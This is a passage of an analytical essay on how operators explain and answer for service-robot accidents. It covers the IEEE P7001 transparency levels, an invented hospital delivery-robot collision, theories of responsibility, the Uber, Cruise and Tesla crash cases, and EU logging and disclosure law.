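- accident investigators, who need to trace what led to an accident
- lawyers and expert witnesses, who need to interpret the investigators' findings and may also examine how the company is run.

Each group has its own scale from 0, for no transparency, to 5. To reach a level, a robot or its maker has to provide the feature that the level describes. These are the levels for users and investigators:

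| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and the robot's outputs to its motors |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | The level 2 log in an existing open or industry standard, plus the robot's high-level decisions |
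| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | The level 3 log, plus the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | The level 4 log, plus tools that help investigators visualise it |

Unlike the investigator levels, the user levels do not build on each other, so a robot could answer "why" questions even if it came without a manual.

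The table combines two versions of the draft. *IEEE P7001* leaves level 5 for users undefined, so the table's definition comes from a slightly later draft of August 2021, which Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) used to study the user levels in *Mind The Gap*. They found no significant changes relevant to their work between that draft and the published standard. They did not study the investigator levels, so a hospital that wants to put those into a contract should take the wording from the published standard, which is free.

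*IEEE P7001* works through the example of nextVac, the imaginary company that designs a cleaning robot for hospitals. The company chooses these levels:

| Group | Level | What the company provides |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual and an interactive online guide |
| Public | 1 and 2 | Lights and sounds that indicate what the robot is doing, marked sensors, and public information about its data |
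| Certifiers | 3 | Safety certification, a description of the robot and how the company validated it, and a simulation |
| Investigators | 3 | A log of the robot's main decisions, without personal data |
| Lawyers | 4 | Quality certification, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance and complete audit trails for all three |

The best part of the exercise is that the company has to justify the levels it leaves out. The company decides that the robot does not need to answer "why" questions because it has few behaviours, and that the log does not need to contain reasons because the robot also does not learn.

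The second decision is a mistake. The 02:10 robot has few behaviours too, and its planner does not learn, but the investigator still could not understand why it reversed without seeing the failed steps in its behaviour tree. Level 3 for investigators also requires the log to follow an existing standard. For robots, the draft format for the ethical black box is the obvious candidate.

A robot complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a maker could advertise compliance for a robot that only comes with a manual. *IEEE P7001* warns that a bare claim of compliance is misleading, so a hospital should ask a supplier what level the robot reaches for each of the five groups.

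There is little sign of the standard being used on real robots. *IEEE P7001* expressed the hope that the standard's success would lead to separate versions for fields such as healthcare, but IEEE lists no other standards or current projects from the same working group. ISO/IEC (2025) has published a specification, TS 6254, with goals for explaining AI systems to more groups, including auditors, regulators and people affected by a system. It covers AI in general, so it does not replace a robot standard.

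The levels may also be hard to apply. Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who design or build automated systems, and interviewed 22 of them in late 2021, before the standard came out. Each interviewee considered one of the first three user levels in a scenario about either moderating videos or scoring loan applications. Four found it appropriate, 11 found it appropriate only under certain conditions and seven did not. One engineer could not tell whether a design would meet level 1, because the wording did not specify who the users were or what they needed to know. None of the scenarios involved a robot, but a hospital would have the same difficulty, because a manual written for the nurse may be no use to a porter who reads little English.

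### The collision told to four people

The hospital's investigator has to write the fullest account first, because the others depend on it. Suppose that the robot runs Nav2 and that the investigator has finished all the checks. The file contains the whole timeline and the log entries behind it, and opens like this:

> The robot's clock was two minutes fast at two doors, so the times below are two minutes earlier than it showed. The codes held by the time-stamping service match the recording. No sensor covered the space behind the robot, so contact is inferred from the dip in speed at 02:14:07, the legs in the scan at 02:14:10 and the visitor's statement, which she gave before seeing the log. Recordings from other nights show no similar dip at that spot. The automatic stop was off.

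This version leaves out who parked the bed, who switched off the stop and why, because the recording does not contain that information. The investigator has to get it from interviews and maintenance records. The file is also far too long for anyone who only wants to know about the medicine.

The nurse gets a general picture in everyday words:

> Your delivery arrived at 02:25, eight and a half minutes late, because a parked bed blocked the corridor by the lift. We found no fault that would make the robot late again, but another blocked corridor would delay it.

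This account answers both of the nurse's questions. It leaves out the collision, which did not add to the delay. But the nurse works near the robot, which cannot detect people behind it, so the account should also include the warning "Keep clear of the back of the robot until we have repaired it", even though the nurse did not ask about safety.

The engineer gets the details around the lift, with numbers:

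> At 02:14:06 the robot reversed 0.30 m at 0.15 m/s for 2 seconds, because it had no route and the earlier recovery moves had failed. That is twice the default distance in Nav2. Its speed dipped at 02:14:07 although the commanded speed had not changed, probably because it touched someone. The automatic stop was off, and the robot has no rear sensor. It drove the last 108 m in 180 seconds, its normal speed, so the wheels are probably sound. Before it goes out again, it needs both a rear sensor and the stop switched on, because neither protects people behind it without the other.

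This explanation leaves out the visitor's name, which the engineer does not need, but it also leaves out that the robot bruised her ankle. An engineer who doesn't know about the bruise might fit a rear scanner at the same height as the front one, and it could miss the next person's foot.

The visitor asked why the robot did not stop for her and who will take responsibility. She gets an account in plain words of what happened by the lift:

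> The recording supports your account. We believe our robot reversed into you at 02:14. A parked bed was blocking its way, and it backed up after turning and waiting didn't help. It had no rear sensor, and we had switched off its automatic stop. Either of these alone was enough to keep it from stopping before it hit you. Somebody had also set it to reverse twice as far as usual. At the usual distance, it would probably have stopped just short of you.

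This account leaves out the log entries and the robot's fast clock. If her lawyer later asks for the recording, the moment of contact will be marked 02:16:07, which could look like a discrepancy unless the hospital has explained it. The account also covers responsibility only in part. It includes that "we" switched off the stop and "somebody" changed the distance, but not who decided to sell or buy a robot with no rear sensor.

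### Bystanders who have already left

The visitor got an answer because she could find the hospital and complain to it. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023), in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, point out that explanations given afterwards assume that people still have access to the robot. A pedestrian who passes a delivery robot on the pavement normally has no such access. They also criticise IEEE 7001 because its requirements for the public concern data privacy rather than how a robot should communicate with non-users. That is slightly unfair, since the draft also requires a robot to make clear that it is a machine. But the levels for the public in the nextVac example still would not give a bruised pedestrian an explanation.

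Zhu and colleagues think legibility may help bystanders more. People can tell what a legible robot is about to do by watching it, just as a turn signal shows them which way a car is about to go. A beep and a flashing light before the robot reversed might have spared the visitor her bruise, which would have helped her more than any account written afterwards.

Signals can also fail when people are listening to music or can't see a light. In one of the paper's imagined cases, a legged robot bumps into someone at a blind corner and sits down. Its makers intended this as a safe response, but the person finds the sudden movement threatening.

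Legibility does not help someone who is already hurt, though. Bystanders can get an explanation without access to the robot, but they need a way to reach the operator. The place and rough time the visitor gave were enough for the investigator to find the collision. A pavement robot should therefore carry a phone number, its operator's name and an identity number large enough to photograph, and the operator should answer people who are not its customers.

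Some explanations can be given before anything happens. Papagni and Koeszegi (2022), in *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots*, argue that robots in public places should start by explaining basics such as what they are for and what they can and cannot do, because strangers have no experience of them. A notice on the 02:10 robot could have explained that the robot could not detect people behind it. The notice would probably also have made someone at the hospital ask why the robot was allowed to reverse.

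### Explanations that make people too confident

Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, found that a poor explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate. They analysed responses from 238 members of the public who watched videos of a simulated inspection robot failing five missions. After each video, participants chose the cause of the failure and rated their confidence, then did both again after reading the robot's explanation.

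In one mission, the robot's battery ran low. Different participants read one of these types of explanation:

| Explanation | What it contained | Correct answers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The robot's goal | Little change | Little change |
| Action | It could not follow its planned path | Slightly worse, not significant | Little change |
| Action and history | It set off, slowed to a stop and could not continue | Slightly worse, not significant | Rose |
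| Action and cause | It could not reach its destination because it was low on power | Improved | Rose |
| Action, history and cause | It set off, then stopped because it was low on power | Improved | Rose |

A bare list of events therefore made people more confident without making them more likely to be right. For a lay reader, a timeline may be worse than saying almost nothing, even though an operator might consider it the most neutral thing to give a complainant. If the hospital told the nurse only that the robot left the pharmacy, stopped by the lift and then continued, the nurse might conclude with some confidence that the lift had broken down.

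Participants who were given both the history and the cause trusted the robot most. Their trust was reasonable in this study because the causes were true. Robb and colleagues suspect that expert operators would prefer shorter explanations.

*IEEE P7001* lists overconfidence as an open problem for the standard, and cites research in which explanations made people too confident in a model. This is a good reason to test explanations but a weak reason to withhold them, since explanations that gave the true cause left people both more confident and more often right. A hospital could show a draft account of an incident to ten staff who know nothing about it, and ask them what caused the incident and how sure they are. If several are sure and wrong, the account needs rewriting.

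### Accounts that are true but leave out the important part

The hospital could have sent the visitor a much shorter account: "A parked bed blocked the robot's way, so it had to back up, and we believe it touched you." This is all true, but it leaves out the missing sensor and the disabled stop, so she would probably think the collision was bad luck.

Papagni and Koeszegi argue that explanations for non-experts should aim for plausibility, which explainer and listener work out in conversation. They say people look for a story that makes sense more than for a perfectly accurate one. They are right that no explanation of a robot's reasoning is complete and that people need to be able to ask more. They also want explanations to cover the most likely causes.

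But plausibility is a poor test when only one side has the recording. The visitor might well find the short account plausible, and nothing in it would prompt her to ask about an automatic stop she has never heard of. The IEEE definition of transparency is only a little better. It requires information to be honest and relevant to the causes of what the robot did, but not to include all the important causes. The bed was a cause, so the short account arguably meets the definition.

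Shortening an account can also remove the wording that shows how certain its claims are. In the investigator's file, the contact is an inference. The visitor's version conveys this with "we believe", but an editor who wanted a warmer letter might cut those words. That would do her little harm in this case, but if the robot had recorded no dip in speed, the same kind of edit could turn "we found no evidence of contact" into "the robot did not touch you".

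Giving everyone the full file can also hide important facts. A nurse with the whole timeline would have to find one line about a bed among hundreds of entries, and the extra sensor graphs in the RONAR study did not help people find failures. Different versions for different people make sense as long as the hospital follows rules about what it may leave out.

Any version for an injured person should include every cause that the operator or the maker could have prevented. Every reader should be warned about any remaining danger, whether or not they asked. The short versions should sound no more certain than the full one, and each should explain how to request more detail. The hospital can still protect privacy by telling the nurse that the robot hits people behind it without saying whom it hit.

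These rules would make the nurse's account only a sentence or two longer. They would be more uncomfortable for the hospital, which would have to tell the visitor about its own mistake before she had any reason to suspect one. If the hospital's lawyers review the letter, they are most likely to remove the sentence about the automatic stop. Somebody outside the hospital should therefore be able to compare the letter with the investigator's file.

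## Who answers for what the robot did

In its letter, the hospital told the visitor that "somebody" had doubled the reversing distance, but not who would answer for her injury. That depends on decisions people made in the months before the trip.

### The parts of accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify some conduct, the forum is entitled to ask about it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

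In the hospital's case, the forum could be the visitor, the hospital's board, a safety inspector or a court. The letter and the investigator's file are accounts, and the consequences could range from an apology to compensation or a ban on using the robot. Accountability fails if any part is missing. An operator that publishes all its logs but takes no questions is open but not accountable. A manager who resigns without explaining what happened isn't accountable either, despite having faced consequences.

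Bovens also describes the problem of many hands, where it is hard to hold any one person responsible for a result because many people contributed to it. In the problem of many eyes, an organisation answers to several forums at once, each with its own questions and standards. A delivery robot raises both problems, because designers, installers, technicians and porters all affect what it does, and an injured visitor, an insurer and a regulator may all want to know what it did.

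### Why the robot cannot be the one who answers

A robot can supply much of the account of what it did. Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, in *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, discuss robots that use their own data recorders to explain their actions, such as slowing down for a pedestrian. This could help most after accidents that nobody saw. They cite a survey on the "Molly problem", in which an empty driverless car hits a girl crossing the road alone, with no witnesses. In the survey, 73% of respondents expected a ban on driving software that could not recall such a collision. Most also wanted the software to store when and where the collision happened, and whether and when it had recognised the girl as a person.

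A robot can't fulfill the other parts of accountability. It owns nothing, so it can't pay compensation. If an inspector orders the hospital to switch it off, the hospital bears the loss. It can't promise to do better, because engineers decide whether its software changes. Salvini and colleagues add that a robot can't testify because it is not a legal person, although a court may accept its account as evidence, since the account is another way of presenting its stored data.

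Courts should treat such evidence with care, because the maker wrote the software that produces it and may be a party to the dispute. Salvini and colleagues repeat a warning from legal scholars that a car maker could reduce its liability by setting a drowsiness alarm to go off at the first sign of drowsiness, so that after a crash the record would show that the driver had been warned. They also point out that UK common law presumes a computer was working properly, so anyone who doubts its output needs an expert. They add that judges may trust a machine's account more than a person's.

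A robot's report can also be wrong without anyone having tampered with it. The 02:10 robot's own account, for example, would leave out the visitor. Self-reports are more useful for flagging a possible incident than for establishing what happened. A robot that detects a possible collision could send a notice and a copy of its data to someone outside the company before anyone has had time to decide what to say. Salvini and colleagues rightly insist that investigators should always be able to extract the raw data as well.

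### The responsibility gap

If the robot cannot answer, some person or organisation has to. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can fairly do so:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict its behaviour well enough and control it.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The maker answers for a machine that does not work as described, and the operator answers for using it wrongly.
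3. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules, so neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict what it will do.
4. Nobody therefore meets the condition for some of the machine's actions.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer for choices the weapon made on its own, and that punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Since a just war requires that somebody can answer for civilian deaths, he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

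A good record cannot give anyone control they lacked at the time, but it can help them predict what the robot will do next. Suppose a robot with a learned controller starts cutting the corner by a ward door. The first collision there might surprise everybody. But if the logs already contained ten near misses at that corner, the operator could have known about the risk and can no longer claim that the robot was unpredictable. The responsibility gap that Matthias describes therefore shrinks as the operator collects records, provided that somebody reads them.

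Sparrow's objection is harder to answer with a record, because a weapon's choice would still be the weapon's even if it were perfectly logged. But the objection depends on a demand specific to killing in war, so it does not imply that a hospital may never use a robot whose collisions are sometimes nobody's fault.

One reply to both is to separate paying from blaming. A law can make operators pay for any harm their robots do, even when they are not at fault, as many places do with dog owners. Singh (2026) cites a European Parliament analysis in *Who Is Liable When an Autonomous Robot Makes a Dangerous Decision?* that favours this approach together with compulsory insurance, on the grounds that operators are best placed to manage the daily risks. The record then matters less for proving fault and more for proving that the robot caused the harm. This settles the visitor's costs, but she may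 also want somebody to admit wrongdoing. John Danaher warned in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that when people want to punish someone and no suitable target exists, they may pick an unsuitable one.

### Someone who understood the robot

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for saying that people control such a system. Under the tracking condition, the system has to respond to people's reasons for and against an action. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system has to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

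An organisation has to meet the tracing condition before any accident happens. If it cannot name the person the condition requires, it should not be running the robot yet. If it runs the robot anyway, whoever allowed that bears some responsibility, so the lack of such a person does not excuse anybody.

Records matter more for this theory than for the others, but the robot's log of sensor readings and speeds is the wrong kind of record. To trace the 02:10 collision to a person, an investigator needs a history of the robot's settings that shows who changed each one, when and why, and what that person knew about the rest of the robot. A name alone is not enough, because someone who signs a form without understanding what the robot cannot detect does not meet the condition.

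### Blaming the nearest person

Organisations can also find someone to blame too easily. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system often takes the blame, even with little control over what happened, and that this protects the technology and the companies behind it. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

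A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how far a good record helps in deciding who is responsible. An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found from the car's data that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The car's factory-fitted automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The board also criticised Uber's safety management. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

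The public got a much fuller explanation from the record than "the driver wasn't looking", but the record did not change who ended up in court. To examine the organisations as well, an investigator needs the purchase documents, the risk assessment and the staffing plan.

### What the Cruise car did

Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs Cruise's most serious accident from reports the company commissioned. At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside and no continuous remote supervision was crossing a junction beside a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and knocked her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. The Nissan's driver fled.

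The Cruise car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and was pulling over to get out of traffic. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software did not identify them as a person's. The car made its final stop only after one of its wheels had started to slip. Without the wheel slip, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

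Like the hospital robot, the car carried out a routine manoeuvre without detecting the person it was hurting. The case also shows why a robot's own account is not enough, since this car would have reported a side impact because it had classified the collision as one.

The police considered the Nissan's driver most at fault. Cruise's investigators correctly pointed out that the accident would not have happened without the Nissan, but according to Koopman, the Cruise car would have avoided the woman altogether if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. The engineering firm that Cruise hired found no hardware or software failure, but Koopman considered the design itself inadequate.

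### What the company told people

Cruise (2024) published a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. The report shows in unusual detail how a company handled its own record.

The Cruise car sent a 14-second clip to remote staff in Arizona within minutes. The clip showed the Nissan hitting the woman but ended before the dragging. Early news stories had blamed the Cruise car alone, so managers spent the night using the clip to correct them. Remote staff had connected while the car was still moving, but Koopman found no sign that they passed on what they had seen. The full video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14 am, but the system did not alert anyone until 6:28 am. Meanwhile, an engineer worked out from technical data that the car had dragged the woman and told colleagues at 3:45 am.

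More than 100 employees knew by the morning. Senior managers decided not to correct the press statement, and staff were still telling reporters that afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her.

Cruise planned to play officials the full video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions. City police, fire and transport officials saw all of it and discussed the dragging. The other meetings went badly. On a call with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, the connection kept failing. At least two people on the call recalled that the presenter paused the video after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, although one of its lawyers had called it the "biggest issue" while preparing for the call.

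The regulators received these accounts:

| Regulator | What Cruise told it on 3 October | When it received the full video | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A call and a written report, neither of which mentioned the dragging | 3 October | $1.5 million penalty, September 2024 |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars | A meeting in which nobody mentioned the dragging | 13 October | Permit suspended, 24 October 2023 |
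| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides | A phone call saying that the car had stopped immediately | 19 October | $112,500 penalty, June 2024 |

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two grounds: the car was unsafe because it had moved with a pedestrian underneath, and the company had misrepresented safety information. The agency maintains that the footage Cruise showed it ended at the first stop and that it learned about the rest from another government body. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had more likely played the full video, but connection problems hid the end. One Cruise employee at the meeting agreed with the DMV.

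Cruise had nine camera views of the crash but no reliable record of what it had shown the regulator, and a forensic search of the presenter's computer could not establish it. The company also could not tell which employees had opened the photographs of the blood trail, because its database recorded only who had entered the incident file. Operators should therefore log who opens each recording and keep an exact copy of what they show to each party.

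### What the regulators punished

According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise had already sent the agency the full video when it filed its written report later on 3 October. The reporting rules required a description of what happened before, during and after the crash, but the report left out the dragging. The follow-up report of 11 October also left it out, and Cruise first included it on 3 November.

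Officials use a company's written report to decide where to look, and an agency that receives many reports can't be expected to check each one against the footage. An omission from the report can therefore hide an event even if the company has handed over the video, though Cruise's lawyers could reasonably dispute this. NHTSA discovered Cruise's omission only because it had asked for the video and watched it.

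The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) explains that a company can break the commission's rules by leaving out essential facts, whether or not it means to mislead. Cruise's employees told Quinn Emanuel that the commission had declined an offer to see the video. Cruise first offered $75,000 to settle. A judge at the CPUC asked why it should not pay the daily maximum for the whole period:

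15 days × $7,500 = $112,500

The company raised its offer to that amount, and the CPUC accepted the settlement on 20 June, according to its *Monthly Activity Report* (2024). Claims Journal (2024) confirms the sum.

In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The company agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors can revive the charge if it breaks the terms of a three-year agreement.

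Ten months earlier, Quinn Emanuel, the law firm representing Cruise and GM, had concluded without interviewing any regulators that the evidence so far did not establish any intention to mislead them. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, noticed that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's. Still, the published report contains most of the embarrassing detail, and prosecutors counted its publication in the company's favour. A company-funded inquiry can give a good account of what happened, but someone else should judge it.

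The three payments come to about $2.1 million. All were penalties for incomplete reporting, and none compensated the woman. Cruise also lost its chief executive and cut 24% of its staff, and GM stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. Koopman argues that the failure to disclose, more than the crash, was probably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its service.

The record was intact throughout, but how quickly a regulator could check the company's account against it depended on whether the regulator had a copy. NHTSA could do so within hours, while the DMV, which had only watched the video on a shared screen, had to wait ten days. After a serious accident, an operator should give the regulator the file itself, along with a written description of the worst thing in it.

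### When the injured side has to find the data

Regulators can demand a video, but an injured person usually has to sue for it. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the crash data took about five years to come out. In April 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone.

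The Washington Post reported in 2025 that the car had sent a file of crash data to Tesla within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the data. An expert working for the lawyers then found traces of the transfer on the car's computer, and Tesla located the file. The company denied hiding it deliberately.

In August 2025 a jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The driver had admitted to being distracted and could easily have taken all the blame, as Elish would predict. Examining Tesla's part as thoroughly as the driver's took a determined legal team and an expert who could read the car's memory.

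The hospital visitor is in a similar position to these families. She has no power to demand anything and probably can't pay an expert, but with the time-stamped codes she at least wouldn't have to prove that a recording exists.

Companies may also withhold data to protect privacy. Salvini and colleagues give the examples of Apple, which refused to unlock the phone of one of the attackers in the 2015 San Bernardino shooting, and Amazon, which at first refused to give police the data from a murder suspect's smart speaker. A hospital has a better reason than either company because its recordings show patients. But it can blur faces or give the file to an independent investigator, so privacy does not justify withholding the whole recording.

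No public investigation of a delivery-robot or humanoid accident seems to be as detailed as these, so it is unknown whether the companies that run such robots disclose more or less than Cruise did.

### Who answers for the 02:10 collision

Suppose the investigator in the invented case reads the maintenance records and interviews everyone involved. The maker had mentioned the missing rear sensor in the manual. The installer had doubled the reversing distance so that the robot could get clear of trolleys, and had not told the hospital. In the spring, the hospital's facilities manager had the automatic stop switched off because the robot kept halting in crowded corridors. On the night, a porter left a bed by the lift because the ward had no room for it.

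| Who | Best defence | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The manual mentioned the missing sensor | Selling a robot that reverses without detecting people, and changing its settings without telling the hospital |
| Hospital | The stop would not have worked at the rear anyway | Switching off a safety function, and running the robot among visitors without checking what it could detect |
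| Porter | Porters often leave beds there, and no rule forbade it | Telling the investigator what happened |

The porter is the person most likely to be blamed unfairly, because it is easy to find out who moved the bed. But the porter could not have foreseen the collision. If the hospital had a rule about keeping the lift area clear, the porter should answer for breaking that rule, but not for the injury to the visitor's ankle.

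The maker's defence is stronger against the hospital than against the visitor. A warning in a manual tells the buyer to take precautions, but the person standing behind the robot will never read it. The maker knew the robot would reverse in corridors with people in them, and a rear sensor was the obvious precaution.

The hospital's defence is true of this collision. But the facilities manager believed the stop protected people on all sides and had it switched off anyway, so the hospital still has to answer for the risk it took with everyone the robot passed.

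This robot does not learn, and it did what its settings made it do, so there is no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. The case is instead a problem of many hands. The installer knew about the missing sensor and the longer reverse but not about the stop. The manager knew about the stop but had missed the line about the sensor. Nobody understood the whole robot, so the robot failed the tracing condition before it left the pharmacy. The hospital should appoint one person to approve every change to a safety setting, using a list of what the robot cannot detect. The maker should have to report its own changes to that person.

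A learned controller would not change much about who is responsible. The hospital might be unable to explain why the robot reversed at that moment, but the hospital would still have decided to let it reverse without a rear sensor.

The hospital should answer to the visitor for everything, including the maker's part, and then recover a share of the cost from the maker. She was on the hospital's premises and had no dealings with the maker. If the hospital answered only for its own part, it and the maker could each blame the other. The hospital should also give the full recording to an outside body that can judge its conduct, such as a safety regulator, with a covering note that begins with the contact and the disabled stop.

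The hospital can then replace "somebody" in its letter:

> The manufacturer's installer doubled the reversing distance without telling us. Our facilities manager had the automatic stop switched off, and we did not check whether the robot could detect people behind it. You don't need to contact the manufacturer. The hospital takes responsibility for your injury and will pay your costs. The robot will stay out of use until it can detect people behind it and stop for them.

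## What the law requires to be recorded and disclosed

The hospital in the invented case voluntarily told the visitor about the disabled stop and the longer reverse. As of 6 December 2026, no EU product rule requires a delivery robot to record its trips. Several new rules take effect soon, but they mostly give public authorities and courts access to the record, so they do little for a visitor who only writes a letter.

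### What applies on 6 December 2026

The EU's current machine safety law dates from 2006 and does not require logging. Makers can put machines on the market under this law through 19 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from the German testing company TÜV NORD. The change in law does not affect machines already in use. Shops can go on selling older stock, according to *Mähroboter*, an item about robot lawnmowers from the Austrian news outlet Heute. A hospital buying a robot in 2027 should therefore ask when the maker or importer first supplied it.

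Makers already have one reporting duty, under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. Since 11 September 2026, they have had 24 hours to warn the authorities after learning that attackers are exploiting a security hole in a product, or that a severe incident has affected its security. They must send a fuller notification within 72 hours. *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the duty covers products already on the market. If a hacker had switched off the 02:10 robot's automatic stop, the maker would probably have had to report it, but this law doesn't require anyone to report it when the hospital's own manager does the same thing.

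The table gives the EU dates that matter for an audit. Only the first two rows apply on 6 December 2026.

| Starts | Rule | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | People can get a copy of the data an organisation holds about them |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act, first part | Makers report exploited security holes and severe security incidents |
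| 9 December 2026 | New Product Liability Directive | Courts can order disclosure, for products supplied from that day |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | New machines log software changes, and some log their safety decisions |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act, for listed uses such as recruitment | High-risk AI systems keep automatic logs |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act, main part | Makers meet security requirements for digital products |
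| 2 August 2028 | AI Act for AI in other products, and matching rules for machinery | AI safety functions keep automatic logs |

### The logs in the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers mobile robots but not ordinary road vehicles, which have their own approval rules. Its Annex III lists the safety requirements that makers must build into their machines. These are the ones about records:

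| What the machine must record | Which machines | How long | Who may ask for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of any intervention in its software, or change to its software or configuration | All | No period given | Nobody named |
| A log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after the machine was supplied | All | Five years after the upload | A national authority, with a reasoned request |
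| Data on how its safety software reached decisions | Machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and varying levels of autonomy | One year after collection | A national authority, with a reasoned request |

If these rules had applied to the 02:10 robot, it would have had to keep evidence that somebody doubled its reversing distance and switched off its stop. Instead, the investigator had to reconstruct both changes from maintenance records and interviews. But the Regulation does not require the evidence to include the name of the person who made a change or the reason for it.

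No requirement covers speeds, positions or laser scans. The third row would not apply to the 02:10 robot either, because that robot does not learn. Its maker could sell it in 2027 with a complete software history and no record of its journeys.

"Self-evolving" is less clear when applied to a robot whose maker trained its learned model before sale and then froze it. The maker could argue that a frozen model does not evolve. That reading would defeat much of the requirement's purpose, since a frozen model's decisions are just as hard to reconstruct without data. Industry groups have complained that a similar phrase elsewhere in the Regulation has no settled meaning, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, while the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) considers it clear enough.

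The Regulation also leaves open how much decision data is enough. The behaviour tree status log in the simulated hospital grew by 3 MB an hour. If a log of that size is enough, a robot that works 18 hours a day needs about 20 GB of storage for the year. If the data has to include the laser scans behind each decision, the robot needs nearly 10 TB. Makers will prefer the interpretation that requires less data unless a standard or an authority rules it out.

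The two logs with time limits exist "exclusively" to show an authority that the machine meets Annex III. Some restriction on their use is reasonable, because a log of who changed what also records staff at work. But the visitor, her lawyer and a safety representative cannot use the Regulation to see either log. A maker might even argue that "exclusively" stops a court from using them. That seems wrong, since a court would order disclosure under a different law, but the question has not yet come before a judge.

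The Regulation also requires an autonomous mobile machine to have, where relevant, a function that lets a supervisor check on it remotely and alerts the supervisor to dangerous situations. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive. The Moxi hospital robot can finish a delivery without Wi-Fi, which could conflict with this rule, depending on how authorities interpret "where relevant". The Regulation does not explicitly require the machine to log its alerts, so an investigator might not be able to establish whether the supervisor received one.

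Machines that learn must also, where relevant, communicate what they are going to do and why in terms their operators can understand. This is the closest the Regulation comes to a duty to explain, but it covers planned actions rather than past ones and does not require explanations to passers-by.

In the *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), the machine tool association CECIMO and other industry groups asked to postpone the requirements for software evidence and the five-year log until 11 December 2027, when the main part of the Cyber Resilience Act starts to apply. They argued that the requirements were unclear, the supporting standards would arrive too late, and companies would have to go through compliance twice. According to IBF Solutions, they estimated that compliance costs more than €1 million for each platform design. ETUC replied that companies that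 had not prepared since learning of the requirements would not prepare if given more time.

In April, the European Commission foresaw no delay, according to the draft minutes of its *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). Standards bodies aimed to publish the main supporting standard in October 2026, less than four months before the deadline. The industry's complaint about timing is reasonable, although manufacturers hardly need a new standard to log who changed a setting.

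### What the AI Act adds

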